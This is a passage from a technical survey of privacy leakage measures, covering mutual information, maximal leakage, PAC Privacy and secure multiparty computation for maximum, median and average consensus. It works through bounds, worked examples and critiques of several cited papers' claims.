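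I(X_i; O) ≥ ½ log₂(2πeσ²) − ½ log₂(2πeD) = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

and therefore

D ≥ σ² · 2^(−2I)

Each leaked bit can at most halve the attacker's typical error. Gaussian noise reaches this limit. For example, when the noise has the same variance σ² as the data, half a bit leaks and the best estimate has a mean squared error of σ²/2.

| Leak in bits | Highest chance of guessing one of 2²⁰ values | Lowest typical error for Gaussian data, in standard deviations | Highest membership advantage | The same by √(2I) |
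|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11% | 0.993 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| 0.1 | 0.86% | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 6.8% | 0.50 | 1 | no limit |
| 2 | 12.8% | 0.25 | 1 | no limit |

For m independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ², a leak of I bits leaves a mean squared error of at least σ² · 2^(−2I/m) per number. If an image consisted of 3,072 such numbers, a leak of 100 bits would reduce the root mean squared error by at most about 2 percent. This limit applies to the average over the image, and all 100 bits could concern a single pixel.

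Real images are harder because neighbouring pixels depend on each other. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) uses a more general bound that contains the differential entropy of the data in place of σ². It considers an adversary who knows every training record except one and sees the model's weights after every step, and it measures how much this adversary learns about the remaining record. When training clips each record's gradient and adds Gaussian noise, the noise level and the fraction of records used per step give a bound on this leak before training starts.

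The general bound can be very weak for a whole image, so Bourne and Allison rotate the image data, cut it into small blocks and bound the error in each block. Small blocks have more entropy per number, which strengthens the bound, but the leaked information could all be about any one block, so the calculation has to assume the full leak for each block. The method picks the block size that gives the strongest bound. On four image datasets, it guarantees some reconstruction error even at ε above 10, where differential privacy is usually considered weak.

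A large guaranteed error is reassuring only if the error measure fits the harm. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, discuss a message that reproduces a string of n random bits either exactly or with every bit flipped, depending on a hidden coin flip. The adversary's best estimate of each bit is still wrong half the time, as it would be without the message, but only two candidates for the string remain. The mutual information between the string and the message is n − 1 bits, which reflects this leak. Bourne and Allison let the analyst choose the features in which to measure error, for example neural network features that track how similar two images look to people.

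### Two mechanisms that leak one bit

Suppose a secret consists of 1,000 random bits. Mechanism A publishes the whole secret with probability 0.001 and otherwise publishes a blank. Mechanism B always publishes only the first bit. A leaks 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 bit on average, and B leaks 1 bit every time, so the mutual information I(X; O) is 1 bit for both.

An adversary with one guess at the whole secret succeeds against A about once in a thousand times, and against B with probability 2⁻⁹⁹⁹, or about 2 in 10³⁰¹. If the adversary wants only the first bit, B is worse because it reveals that bit, while A raises the chance of a correct guess from 50 to 50.05 percent.

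Smith made this argument with two programs whose risks mutual information ranks in the wrong order. Each program takes a random 1,000-bit number. The first publishes the number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise publishes a 1. It leaks about 125.2 bits, and an adversary can guess the number at least one time in eight. The second publishes the number's last 126 bits. It leaks slightly more, but the chance of guessing the number is only 2⁻⁸⁷⁴. Counting the guesses an adversary needs on average does not fix this, because the average can be huge even when the first guess has a good chance of being right.

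Smith proposed directly measuring the chance that an attacker's first guess is correct. He calls the probability of the most likely value the vulnerability of the secret, and measures uncertainty by its negative logarithm, the min-entropy.

### Maximal leakage

Issa and colleagues extend this idea to adversaries whose target the designer doesn't know. The target may be any discrete quantity U that depends on the secret, perhaps with some randomness, such as a password that influences the timing of keystrokes. Maximal leakage is the largest factor by which the view can multiply the chance of guessing U correctly, over all possible U, written as a logarithm. For discrete variables it has a simple formula:

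maximal leakage = log₂ Σ_o max_x P(o | x)

Maximal leakage is the base-2 logarithm of a sum over all possible outputs o, where each term is the highest probability of o under any value x of the secret. Mechanism A has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ outputs that each reach a probability of 0.001, plus a blank with probability 0.999, so its maximal leakage is log₂(0.001 · 2¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.999), or about 990 bits. Mechanism B has two outputs that each reach probability 1, so its maximal leakage is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

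The 990 bits mean that A can multiply the chance of a correct guess by 2⁹⁹⁰. For the whole secret, this raises the chance from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to about one in a thousand, a small risk even though 990 bits sounds like near-total exposure. If the disclosure probability were one in a million, the figure would still be about 980 bits.

To compute maximal leakage, the analyst needs to know which data values are possible, but not how likely each one is. Maximal leakage is never below mutual information and can exceed it by any factor. If a yes-or-no answer is truthful with probability 0.51, the maximal leakage is 0.029 bit and the mutual information is 0.00029 bit, a hundred times less. Each measure has its own conversion to a limit on the adversary's success rate, and both conversions correctly give 51 percent. *Maximal Leakage of Masked Implementations Using Mrs. Gerber's Lemma for Min-Entropy* (2023)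 proves that, in the version of Fano's inequality for maximal leakage, a conditional form of the measure gives the exact success rate when the secret is uniform.

Maximal leakage has a serious drawback for distributed learning. Its continuous version replaces the sum with an integral, which is infinite for Gaussian data with Gaussian noise, however strong the noise. This is because every message, however extreme, is highly likely under some value of the data. The sum of a hundred participants' Gaussian numbers leaks only 0.0072 bit of mutual information about each participant, but its maximal leakage is infinite. Limiting the data to an interval of width w makes the maximal leakage finite. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, it is log₂(1 + w/(σ√(2π))).

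### What mutual information still guarantees

Fano's inequality gives mutual information a meaning for secrets by using it to limit an attacker's average success rate, although Issa and colleagues object that the measure gets its practical meaning from transmitting and compressing data, which are different problems from keeping a secret. The limit holds for both mechanisms above. For one bit leaked about a 1,000-bit secret, the full inequality allows a success rate of 0.101 percent. Mechanism A reaches 0.1 percent, so Smith is right that Fano's inequality cannot be strengthened much in general. A designer who uses this limit does not underestimate the danger from A, but greatly overestimates the danger that B poses to the whole secret. Mutual information is therefore better for guaranteeing a limit on average success than for ranking mechanisms.

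Mutual information also has a chain rule, which can be used to add up the losses in a long protocol. Maximal leakage adds up over independent pairs of secrets and outputs, but it has no equally simple rule for splitting the total exactly among repeated messages about the same data.

### PAC Privacy: setting the noise by simulation

Xiao and Devadas built a method called PAC Privacy on the conversion from bits to success rates (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory). The designer chooses which attack to prevent and what success rate to tolerate, and the inequality converts these choices into a budget of mutual information. For example, if a record is one of 100 equally likely values, a budget of 1 nat limits the chance of identifying it to 36 percent. If the same budget covers a dataset of 50 such records, drawn independently and treated alike by the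 procedure, the limit for each record falls to 6 percent.

To meet the budget, the designer uses the covariance matrix of the simulated outputs, which gives the independent directions in which they vary. If the variances in these directions are λ_1, λ_2 and so on, a budget of B nats calls for Gaussian noise with variance

√λ_i · (√λ_1 + √λ_2 + …)/(2B)

in direction i. With output variances of 100 and 1 and a budget of half a nat, the noise variances are 110 and 11. A simpler rule that treats both directions alike needs 101 in each, for a total of 202 instead of 121. A finite number of simulations gives only an estimate of the λ_i, so the method adds a safety margin and states its guarantee with a chosen confidence.

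The distribution of real data is unknown, so the designer usually creates one by taking a fixed pool of records and training on a random half of it. The adversary may know the entire pool and be uncertain only about which half was used. This makes the guarantee rigorous but leaves half the records unused.

In distributed learning no single party holds the pool, so the participants would have to run the simulations jointly. Xiao and Devadas treat this as an extension that needs a secure protocol.

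Later methods need less computation to find the noise and add an amount closer to the minimum. Sridhar, Xiao and Devadas published a more efficient version in 2025. In MIT News' *New method efficiently safeguards sensitive AI training data*, Sridhar says that with a stable algorithm "you can essentially get privacy for free", but this is true only where the output hardly depends on the data. In *Residual-PAC Privacy*, Zhang and Vorobeychik instead track the uncertainty that remains after a release, and correct for the excess noise from the Gaussian bound.

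*PAC-Private Databases* (Sridhar, Noguera and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to databases. DuckDB's *Automatic query privatization using the PAC Privacy framework* describes an extension that adds the noise automatically and lets users set the mutual information bound, which defaults to 1/128. If the bound is in nats, this default limits balanced membership inference to a success rate of 56.2 percent.

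### Many answers about the same data

If several release procedures are fixed in advance and use independent randomness, the sum of their losses bounds the total loss about the same data. For two outputs, the chain rule gives I(X; Y₁, Y₂) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂|Y₁). Once X is known, Y₁ gives no further information about Y₂, so the second term is at most I(X; Y₂). Xiao and Devadas write that losses cannot in general be added to bound the total, even with independent randomness, but this is wrong for procedures fixed in advance.

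Adding up the bits measured separately for each question fails when the adversary picks its next question after seeing an answer. Suppose the first answer reveals the first 10 bits of a random 20-bit secret. The adversary then asks whether the secret starts with those 10 bits and continues with a 1. For someone who knows nothing about the secret, the answer is "no" 2,047 times out of 2,048 and carries only 0.006 bit. This adversary already knows the first 10 bits, so the answer gives it a full bit. A designer who measures each question separately would miss almost all of what the second answer reveals.

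*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) solves this problem for models that answer questions from outside users. The operator draws 128 overlapping subsets from a data pool, with each record in half of them, and trains one model on each subset. One subset, picked at random, is the secret. After every answer, the operator updates the probability that the best possible adversary would assign to each subset being the secret. It then sets the noise for the next answer according to how much the models disagree, weighted by those probabilities. With this adjustment, the total loss is at most the sum of the budgets for the individual answers.

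If all 128 models agree, the answer does not depend on the subset and needs no noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the noisy answers were 87.79 percent accurate with a budget of 2⁻³² nats per answer. After a million answers, the total is at most 0.00023 nats, which limits membership inference to a success rate of 51.08 percent. The same total limits an adversary's chance of identifying the right subset to 0.98 percent, compared with 0.78 percent for a blind guess.

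Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, adapt the method to language models, counting each generated token as an answer. They fine-tuned GPT-2-small, an old, small model, on Wikipedia text and kept at least 74 percent of the benefit of fine-tuning under the same limit of 51.08 percent after a million tokens. From the updated probabilities, they estimated that the actual leak was about 17 percent of the amount counted against the privacy budget.

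Their experiment with a canary, a distinctive string planted in the training data, shows how narrow the guarantee is. The membership advantage on the canary was indistinguishable from zero, but the model still produced the string, about equally often whether or not the real subset's model had memorised it. The budget covers only information about which subset is real. Here the adversary is assumed to know every record in the pool already, so printing a record's text adds nothing to the measured leakage. Under I(X_i; O), the text would count as a leak if it is uncertain under the assumed distribution of X_i.

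### Membership as conditional mutual information

A related measure uses n pairs of records, with a fair coin deciding which record of each pair goes into the training set. The adversary knows all the pairs, and the privacy loss is the conditional mutual information between its view and the coin flips, given the pairs. This is at most n bits, even when continuous data would make I(X_i; O) infinite. Guessing one of the coin flips is a balanced membership test, so the √(2I) limit applies to each pair.

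Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, asks how much an accurate model must leak to an observer who sees only one number per pair, the difference between the model's errors on the two records. The theorem covers a family of linear models that includes regularised logistic regression, with at least on the order of n features per record. Consider a training method that gets within α of the best achievable error on every distribution in a certain family, using about as few records as possible. For some distribution in the family, it leaks on the order of n bits. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ to the differences reduces this to the order of

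n/(1 + (τ/α)²)

so noise ten times as large as α cuts the leak roughly a hundredfold. The constants are too loose for calculating an actual budget. In one case the lower bound is 0.0004 times this expression and the upper bound 6.9 times.

In the simplest case, the model is the average of its training records. Including a record pulls the average towards it and shifts the difference for its pair by about 1/n. With many features, the other records change the difference too little to hide this shift, and each pair leaks a constant fraction of a bit. With far fewer features than records, the other records' contributions mostly hide the shift. The theorem is compatible with the tiny budgets of Zhu and colleagues because their users see noisy class labels and never the model's exact errors.

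## What must leak even when the protocol is perfect?

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a function of their inputs without revealing those inputs to each other. Cryptographers compare each protocol with an ideal world, in which a trusted third party collects all the inputs, computes the function, and sends each participant only its output. A real protocol is perfect if an adversary learns no more from it than they would in the ideal world.

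This standard does not limit what the output itself reveals. If two people securely compute their average salary, each can work out what the other earns. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, note that designers usually just assume the participants have agreed on a function that does not reveal too much.

### The lower bound

Corrupt nodes know their own inputs and receive their own outputs, both in the ideal world and in any real protocol. Li and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. If C is the set of corrupt nodes and Y_j is the output of node j, the privacy loss of an honest node i satisfies

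I(X_i; O) ≥ I(X_i; X_j and Y_j for all j in C)

The view O includes everything on the right-hand side, and by the chain rule the rest of the view cannot lower the loss. The right-hand side is therefore the unavoidable leakage, which depends on the function, the data distribution and the choice of corrupt nodes, but not on the messages. A protocol can lower it only by making the outputs less accurate, since Y_j is the output node j receives, including any noise.

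Li and colleagues say that an algorithm achieves perfect individual privacy when the loss equals this bound, provided the bound is below I(X_i; X_i), the loss from full disclosure. The loss can still be large, because the output may reveal a lot about X_i, and so may corrupt nodes' data that is correlated with it.

In their extreme example, the nodes form a ring and each node's output is the input of the node before it. A corrupt node 5 therefore learns X_4 in full, whether its output comes from the trusted party or from any correct protocol. The protocol can be perfect by the cryptographic standard and still leave node 4 with no privacy. If the nodes' data is independent, the other honest nodes lose no privacy.

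Addition leaks less. Suppose three nodes each hold a fair random bit, all three learn the sum, and node 3 is corrupt. Node 3 subtracts its own bit to get the sum of the other two, as in the earlier example of two coin flips, and learns 0.5 bit about each. An outsider who saw only the total would learn 0.31 bit about each node's bit. If node 2 is also corrupt, the adversary learns node 1's bit exactly.

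The loss for the pair is greater than the two individual losses combined. The sum of two fair bits has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and the two bits determine it, so node 3 learns 1.5 bits about the pair but only 0.5 bit about each bit alone. The remaining 0.5 bit is about how the two are related. If the sum is 1, for example, node 3 knows that they differ.

### Larger sums and repeated sums

For N independent numbers with the same distribution, the sum S_N reveals

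I(X_i; S_N) = H(S_N) − H(S_(N−1))

about each of them, because to someone who knows X_i, the uncertainty left in the sum is that of the other N − 1 numbers. Here N counts only the numbers the adversary does not already know. *On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction* (2026) evaluates this for whole numbers spread evenly from 0 to 99. The loss is 0.163 bit for N = 5 and 0.015 for N = 50. From N = 5 upwards, the range of the numbers hardly matters, and the earlier formula for sums of Gaussian numbers is accurate to within 2 percent.

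Baccarini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a study of the gender pay gap in Boston, which used secure computation to average salaries. Its designers recommended at least five contributors. With a typical salary distribution, the loss was below 5 percent of the salary's entropy when at least five honest people besides the target took part, and fell to 1 percent with 24. These are percentages of differential entropy, which depends on the unit used to measure salary. In bits, the Gaussian formula gives losses of about 0.13 and 0.03.

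The study ran again the following year with a different group. If a person's salary is unchanged and half of the other participants are new, the second average raises that person's privacy loss by about 30 percent. With six others, the loss rises from 0.111 to 0.145 bit. At this overlap, the total loss is the same whether the person takes part in both studies or only the first. But if only that person drops out and everyone else's salary is unchanged, subtracting the two sums reveals the missing salary exactly, even if both computations were perfect.

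### Maximum and median

A few faulty or malicious updates can distort an average, so some training systems combine updates by taking the median of each coordinate, or a trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values before averaging. Other applications need the maximum, for example to choose a leader in a network.

Corrupt nodes can subtract their own inputs from a sum, so those inputs do not affect what they learn from it, but their inputs do affect what they learn from a maximum. Baccarini (2025), in a talk also titled *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, observed in simulations that an attacker learns most by entering a low value, but described the proof as unfinished. The result follows from the data processing inequality. If M is the maximum of the other inputs and the attacker enters a, the output is max(a, M). Anyone who knows this output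 can compute what it would have been for a higher a, so a higher input never reveals more.

Yu and colleagues ask what a maximum or a median must reveal when corrupt nodes work together with an eavesdropper on unencrypted channels. For the maximum, their bound is

I(X_i; O) ≥ I(X_i; X_max, the corrupt nodes' data, and which node holds the maximum)

For the median, it is

I(X_i; O) ≥ I(X_i; X_med, the corrupt nodes' data, and whether each node's value is below, at or above the median)

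No exact protocol over open channels can hide the identity of the holder and the position of each node, which a trusted party would keep to itself.

In the proof for the maximum, the adversary replays the run. It picks an honest node k, keeps all messages fixed, and tries different values for X_k with every possible choice of that node's random numbers. A value passes the test if node k would have sent the same messages, in which case the other nodes would have received the same messages and reported the same maximum. If node k holds the maximum, any other value would change the correct answer, so only the true value can pass. If node k does not hold the maximum, its true value, which is below the maximum, passes. The adversary knows the maximum from a corrupt node's output, so it can tell the two cases apart.

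The median works the same way. Moving a value from one side of the median to the other changes the median, so a value on the wrong side is inconsistent with the result. If a node holds the median itself, any change to its value changes the result. Both arguments assume that there are no ties, which is safe for continuous data.

### How large the extra leak is

With continuous data, both bounds are infinite because every honest node has some chance of holding the maximum or median, and the adversary may then learn a real number exactly. Even the trusted party's output alone gives an infinite loss. A comparison therefore needs discrete data or must be limited to the nodes that do not hold the result.

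The table below is for 15 nodes, one of them corrupt. Each node holds an independent, uniformly random 16-bit number. Losses are in bits per honest node.

| Function | Trusted party | Open channels | Open channels, for a node whose value is not an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.81 | 1.16 | 0.10 |
| Three largest values | 2.43 | 3.45 | 0.31 |
| Median | 0.77 | 2.04 | 1.05 |
| Sum | 0.05 | 16 | 16 |

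When the nodes compute the maximum, most of the privacy loss comes from the one node in 15 that holds it, which loses all 16 bits. The other nodes reveal only that their values are below the maximum, which leaks 1.44/n bits per node on average in a network of n nodes. Computing the median leaks about ten times as much from an ordinary node, because knowing which side of the median a value lies on halves the range of possible values, and this alone reveals one bit.

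The last row follows from the same replay argument. Changing any one input changes the sum, so only each node's true value can pass the test. Computing an exact sum over open channels therefore reveals every node's data, even though a sum is by far the most private of the four functions when a trusted party computes it.

### Reaching the bounds

A simple auction protocol already reached the bound for the maximum in 2004. In Brandt and Sandholm's *(Im)Possibility of Unconditionally Privacy-Preserving Auctions*, the price starts at the highest possible bid and falls step by step, as in a Dutch auction. At each price, every bidder broadcasts one bit, "yes" or "no", and the first "yes" ends the auction. Everyone learns the highest bid and who made it. Apart from ties, the broadcasts reveal nothing else. The protocol can be slow, because bids of v bits can take 2^v − 1 rounds, or 65,535 for 16-bit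 bids. Brandt and Sandholm also show that no protocol with the same privacy is faster in the worst case.

The algorithm of Yu and colleagues works on a similar principle in a peer-to-peer network. It belongs to the PDMM family of optimisation methods, in which neighbours exchange auxiliary variables. In each round t, node i uses these variables to compute a proposal p_i(t) and then sends its neighbours

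x_i(t) = max(p_i(t), X_i)

The auxiliary variables start at random values around an offset large enough that every proposal begins far above all the data. The proposals then gradually fall. As long as p_i(t) is above X_i, the message depends only on earlier messages, and the adversary learns only that X_i is lower. When the proposals reach the largest value in the network, the node holding that value starts sending it, and the proposals stop falling.

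The proposals can overshoot, falling below the maximum before they settle. Another node's value can then become the larger of the two numbers, and that node sends its private data in the clear. A large value of a parameter c prevents this by making the steps smaller, if the starting offset is large enough to match. The algorithm approaches the bound as c grows. The eavesdropper also reads the random starting values and can cancel them out, so the algorithm's privacy comes from the high starting point and the small steps.

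When the target is the median, the values lie on both sides of it. Each node has a window of width 2/(c·d_i), where d_i is its number of neighbours, and it sends X_i whenever X_i falls inside the window. The windows move as the network approaches the median. If they start above all the data, they pass over the values in the upper half on their way down and can expose them. To avoid this, the nodes must start close to the median, but they generally do not know in advance where it is. Without that knowledge, the algorithm usually leaks more than the bound.

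Two earlier papers from the same group claimed better results than these bounds allow. Yu, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Maximum Consensus Without Accuracy Loss*, stated that the leak approaches zero for nodes that do not hold the maximum. In a ten-node network like theirs, such a node leaks 0.14 bit on average just because its value must be below the maximum. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Privacy-Preserving Distributed Median Consensus*, claimed zero leakage for any node whose value stays outside its window. But the messages show on which side of the window the value lies. With five nodes, as in their main experiment, this and the median together leak about 1.13 bits. The proof took it as given that the value stays outside the window, so it left out what the adversary learns from that fact.

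### The experiments

Yu and colleagues simulated 15 nodes placed at random in a unit square, with links between nearby nodes. Each node held a private value drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. They ran 1,000 trials per setting and counted how often a node's message equalled its private value. They also estimated the mutual information between the private value and the message in each round, and divided it by I(X_i; X_i).

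When the nodes computed the maximum, the normalised value for the node holding it reached 1, which is unavoidable. Nodes with values close to the maximum were the most likely to be exposed by overshooting. Increasing c together with a suitable offset made exposure of the other nodes negligible. The results remained exact, whereas adding noise to the data at the start left a permanent error that grew with the noise.

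For the median, starting on one side of the data protected only about half of the nodes. The simulation protected every node except the one holding the median only when it used specially chosen data, with seven values around −5, seven around 5 and one around 0, and started near the middle. Denser networks leaked less in both tasks, partly because a node with more neighbours has a narrower window for the median. In the 2025 experiments with five nodes, Yu and colleagues had also found that starting near the median exposed only the node holding it, while starting far above the data exposed the upper half.

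These simulations confirm when a node sends its private value, but they do not measure the bounds. Each estimate uses one message, while the adversary sees the whole run. For Gaussian data, I(X_i; X_i) is infinite, so the normalised figure is finite only because the estimator uses a finite sample. For the median, a value near zero can still occur when a full bit leaks about which side of the median each node's value is on, because that bit is in the pattern of messages over time.

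### What encryption would remove

Yu and colleagues assume open channels to avoid the overhead of encryption and key management. Private channels can remove the difference between the first two columns of the table, which is 0.35 bit for the maximum, 1.0 for the three largest values, 1.3 for the median and nearly all of the 16 bits for the sum. The loss in the first column remains. *Federated Analytics* (2023), a survey of such computations, makes this point about the median, whose exact value can violate the privacy of the party that holds it.

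Encrypting the links of the existing algorithm would not remove the whole difference. A corrupt neighbour could still read x_i(t) and see when a node stops following the proposals. The nodes would need a different protocol that compares values without showing them to anyone. Brandt and Sandholm note that such a protocol exists for every function if every pair of nodes has a private channel and fewer than half of the nodes are corrupt.

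Without an honest majority, private channels alone are not enough to compute the maximum privately. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a 1 or a 2. The probability of any exchange of messages is the product of one factor that depends on Alice's number and one that depends on Bob's. If Bob holds a 2, the maximum is 2 whatever Alice holds, so the messages must not reveal her number, and her factor must be the same for 1 and 2. The same goes for Bob's factor. But then two 1s would produce the same messages as two 2s, and the protocol would give the wrong answer for one of them. Brandt and Sandholm use a general form of this argument to show that no protocol can compute only the maximum with privacy against every coalition, although it is possible if the protocol also reveals who holds the maximum.

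The second-highest value is even harder to compute privately. *On the existence of unconditionally privacy-preserving auction protocols* (Brandt and Sandholm, 2008) proves that with more than two bidders, no protocol can output the winner and the second-highest bid with this level of privacy, even if it may also reveal who made the second-highest bid.

These limits apply to adversaries with unlimited computing power. If the adversary cannot solve certain hard problems, such as factoring very large numbers, cryptography can protect the inputs for any function. *Secure Computation of the kth-Ranked Element in a Star Network* (2019) describes protocols that use one server to find a maximum or median within seconds for up to 50 clients. *Beyond Yao's Millionaires* (2024) proposes a method that also covers these functions and mentions gradient vectors as possible inputs. Some protocols give up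 a little privacy for speed. *Practically Efficient Secure Computation of Rank-based Statistics Over Distributed Datasets* (2023) finds the median by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes few rounds but reveals information about the overall distribution of the data.

Mutual information does not reflect the protection that public-key encryption provides. In the replay argument, the adversary can try every value and every random choice, so the argument also covers protocols in which the nodes create public encryption keys during the run. For these protocols, I(X_i; O) is as high as the open-channel bound, even if no real eavesdropper could extract the information. The argument fails only if nodes already share secrets that the adversary cannot see, such as random keys as long as the messages. A designer who relies on ordinary public-key encryption has to leave the encrypted messages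 out of O and state the computational assumption separately.

### The trimmed mean

Yu and colleagues compute a trimmed mean from the average of all nodes' values, the K largest values and the K smallest. They give the minimum loss as the information in these extreme values and which nodes hold them, the corrupt nodes' data, and the sums over connected groups of honest nodes. They say this minimum can be reached with random starting values of very large variance.

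This cannot be true over the open channels they assume throughout the paper. Their method includes an exact average, and the replay argument shows that an exact average over open channels reveals every input. The attack is also simple, because a node's first message in the averaging algorithm they use is a known combination of its private value and the starting variables. An eavesdropper who has read those variables can solve for the private value. Li and colleagues, whose result they cite for the average, state that the method needs encrypted channels during initialisation. With that encryption, the sums over honest groups can be the only leak from the averaging step.

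The simulation misses the problem because it tests only the nodes' estimates, not the starting variables. It used 15 nodes and dropped the two largest and two smallest values, and the remaining 11 seemed safe. But over open channels, even a protocol that outputs only the trimmed mean, without the overall average, would expose those 11 values, since changing any of them changes the result. Only the four discarded values could stay partly hidden.

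## How do noise, secret sharing and subspace perturbation compare?

In the average consensus problem, each of n nodes in a network holds a private number X_i. Every node wants to know the average, and nodes can talk only to their neighbours. Peer-to-peer learning solves the same problem when it averages gradients or weights. Li and colleagues use it to compare three protections: independent noise, noise that cancels in the sum, and subspace perturbation, which hides the data behind random starting values that do not affect the result. Each method gets three scores:

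- accuracy, the mutual information between the correct output and the output node i receives
- privacy loss, I(X_i; O)
- robustness, the largest number of corrupt nodes the method tolerates

The accuracy score can miss systematic errors. One-to-one re-encoding does not change mutual information, so an algorithm that always returned exactly twice the average would get the highest score. None of the three methods makes this kind of error, but mean squared error is a safer measure of accuracy, and the group used it in later work.

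The comparison assumes that the private numbers are independent. The adversary knows the size of the network and how many neighbours each node has. Every honest node has at least one corrupt neighbour, so the adversary sees everything the nodes broadcast.

### The unprotected algorithm

Suppose three nodes, each linked to the other two, hold the numbers 2, 5 and 11. In the simplest algorithm, node i uses its own number X_i as its first estimate, so v_i(0) = X_i. In every round, it sends its estimate to its neighbours, then updates it to a weighted average of its own estimate and theirs. With suitable weights, all three estimates approach the average, 6.

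The first message is the private number X_i itself, so the loss is I(X_i; X_i), the value for full disclosure. The optimisation method PDMM, in its usual form, also fully discloses X_i. If all its variables start at zero, node i first sends X_i/(1 + c·d_i), where c is a public constant and d_i is the number of neighbours. The adversary knows c and d_i, so it can solve for X_i.

### Independent noise

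The simplest protection is for each node to draw a random number R_i with mean zero and variance σ², and to start from v_i(0) = X_i + R_i. The nodes then run any averaging algorithm as before. Suppose all nodes except i are corrupt. By the data processing inequality, the later rounds add nothing to the loss, because they depend on X_i only through the starting values. Only node i's own starting value depends on X_i. The others consist of independent data and noise. The loss is therefore

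I(X_i; O) = I(X_i; X_i + R_i)

which the Gaussian noise formula turns into bits. It holds against n − 1 corrupt nodes and needs no encryption.

Adding noise makes the output less accurate, because the output contains the average of all the noise, which has variance σ²/n. For Gaussian data with variance 1, limiting the loss to 0.1 bit requires noise of variance 6.7 at each node. With ten nodes, the output has a typical error of 0.82, although the true average typically lies only 0.32 from its expected value. With 10,000 nodes, the error falls to 0.026.

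Li and colleagues write that the accuracy becomes perfect as n grows. This is true of the squared error but not of their own score. If the data are independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ_X², the variance of the true average also shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The accuracy score is then

½ log₂(1 + σ_X²/σ²)

for every n, which is exactly the privacy loss. Noise that limits the loss to 0.1 bit also limits what the output reveals about the true average to 0.1 bit.

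Adding noise independently at each node also takes more noise than having a trusted party add it directly to the sum. To limit the loss to 0.5 bit, each of ten nodes must add noise with the same variance as its data, so the noise in the sum has ten times that variance. A trusted party would need only a tenth as much variance for the same loss, even against nine corrupt nodes. The nodes need more because corrupt nodes know their own noise and can subtract it.

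### Noise that cancels

Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking pieces, called shares, that reveal the number only to someone who combines enough of them. To compute an average, each node adds a mask that hides its number but cancels out in the sum over all nodes. Every node sends each neighbour a random number over an encrypted channel. A node's mask is the sum of the random numbers it received minus the sum of those it sent.

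In the three-node example, suppose node 1 sends 40 to node 2 and −15 to node 3. Node 2 sends 7 to node 1 and 22 to node 3, and node 3 sends 31 to node 1 and −9 to node 2.

| Node | Private number | Received | Sent | Mask | Starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 + 31 = 38 | 40 − 15 = 25 | 13 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 40 − 9 = 31 | 7 + 22 = 29 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 11 | −15 + 22 = 7 | 31 − 9 = 22 | −15 | −4 |

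Each random number enters one mask with a plus sign and another with a minus sign, so the masks add up to zero. The starting values therefore have the same sum as the private numbers, 18, and the same average, 6. The nodes can broadcast these values openly and run the ordinary algorithm.

Suppose node 3 is corrupt. It knows the four random numbers it exchanged and can remove them from the other nodes' starting values. This leaves X_1 − M = −31 for node 1 and X_2 + M = 38 for node 2, where M = 40 − 7 = 33 is the part of the mask that only nodes 1 and 2 know. Adding the two values gives X_1 + X_2 = 7, which node 3 could also have found by subtracting its own value, 11, from the total. If node 2 is corrupt as well, the adversary knows M and finds X_1 = 2. Node 1 therefore needs at least one honest neighbour to keep X_1 private.

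In a larger network, the adversary can always compute the sum over each honest component, the connected groups that remain when the corrupt nodes are removed. With large enough masks it learns essentially nothing else, and the loss is

I(X_i; O) = I(X_i; sum over the honest component of i)

If all the honest nodes form a single component, this equals the unavoidable leakage.

The masks must hide the private numbers jointly as well as one at a time. Li and colleagues require only that each masked number be independent of X_i, which is too weak. For example, X_1 + M, X_2 + M and X_3 − 2M can each hide their private number, but subtracting the second from the first reveals X_1 − X_2. The exchange above avoids this problem because every link between honest nodes has its own random numbers.

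Small masks leak a little more than the sum. If the data in the three-node example are Gaussian with variance 1 and the random numbers are Gaussian with variance σ², node 3 learns

½ log₂(2 + 1/(2σ²))

bits about X_1. This is 0.66 bit for σ² = 1 and 0.502 bit for σ² = 100, compared with 0.5 bit from the sum alone. Unlike independent noise, larger masks do not reduce the accuracy.

The formula for the unavoidable leakage in the 2020 preprint by Li and colleagues mistakenly uses the sum of the corrupt nodes' numbers. X_i is independent of that sum, so the formula would always give zero. The 2021 journal version corrects this by summing over the honest nodes, which gives 0.13 bit for six honest nodes with Gaussian data.

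### Subspace perturbation

Subspace perturbation gets its noise from the optimisation method. In PDMM, the nodes keep two auxiliary variables for every link. If the network has at least as many links as nodes, some combinations of these variables do not affect the estimates. Nodes can therefore start the auxiliary variables at large random values. The randomness in those combinations persists and keeps hiding the data, while the estimates still converge to the exact average.

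Each node chooses its random values alone and sends them to its neighbours over encrypted channels. With large starting values, Li and colleagues obtain the same three scores as for secret sharing. Unlike secret sharing, subspace perturbation does not need masks that cancel, a technique that relies on the output being a sum. It also works for other convex optimisation problems.

### The three methods side by side

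| | Independent noise | Secret sharing | Subspace perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | error with variance σ²/n | exact | exact |
| Privacy loss | I(X_i; X_i + R_i) | I(X_i; sum over the honest component of i) | same as secret sharing |
| Corrupt nodes tolerated | n − 1 | d_i − 1 | d_i − 1 |
| Encrypted rounds | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nodes must build matching masks | no | yes | no |

The encrypted round is essential. As the replay argument showed, an exact sum computed entirely over open channels reveals every input.

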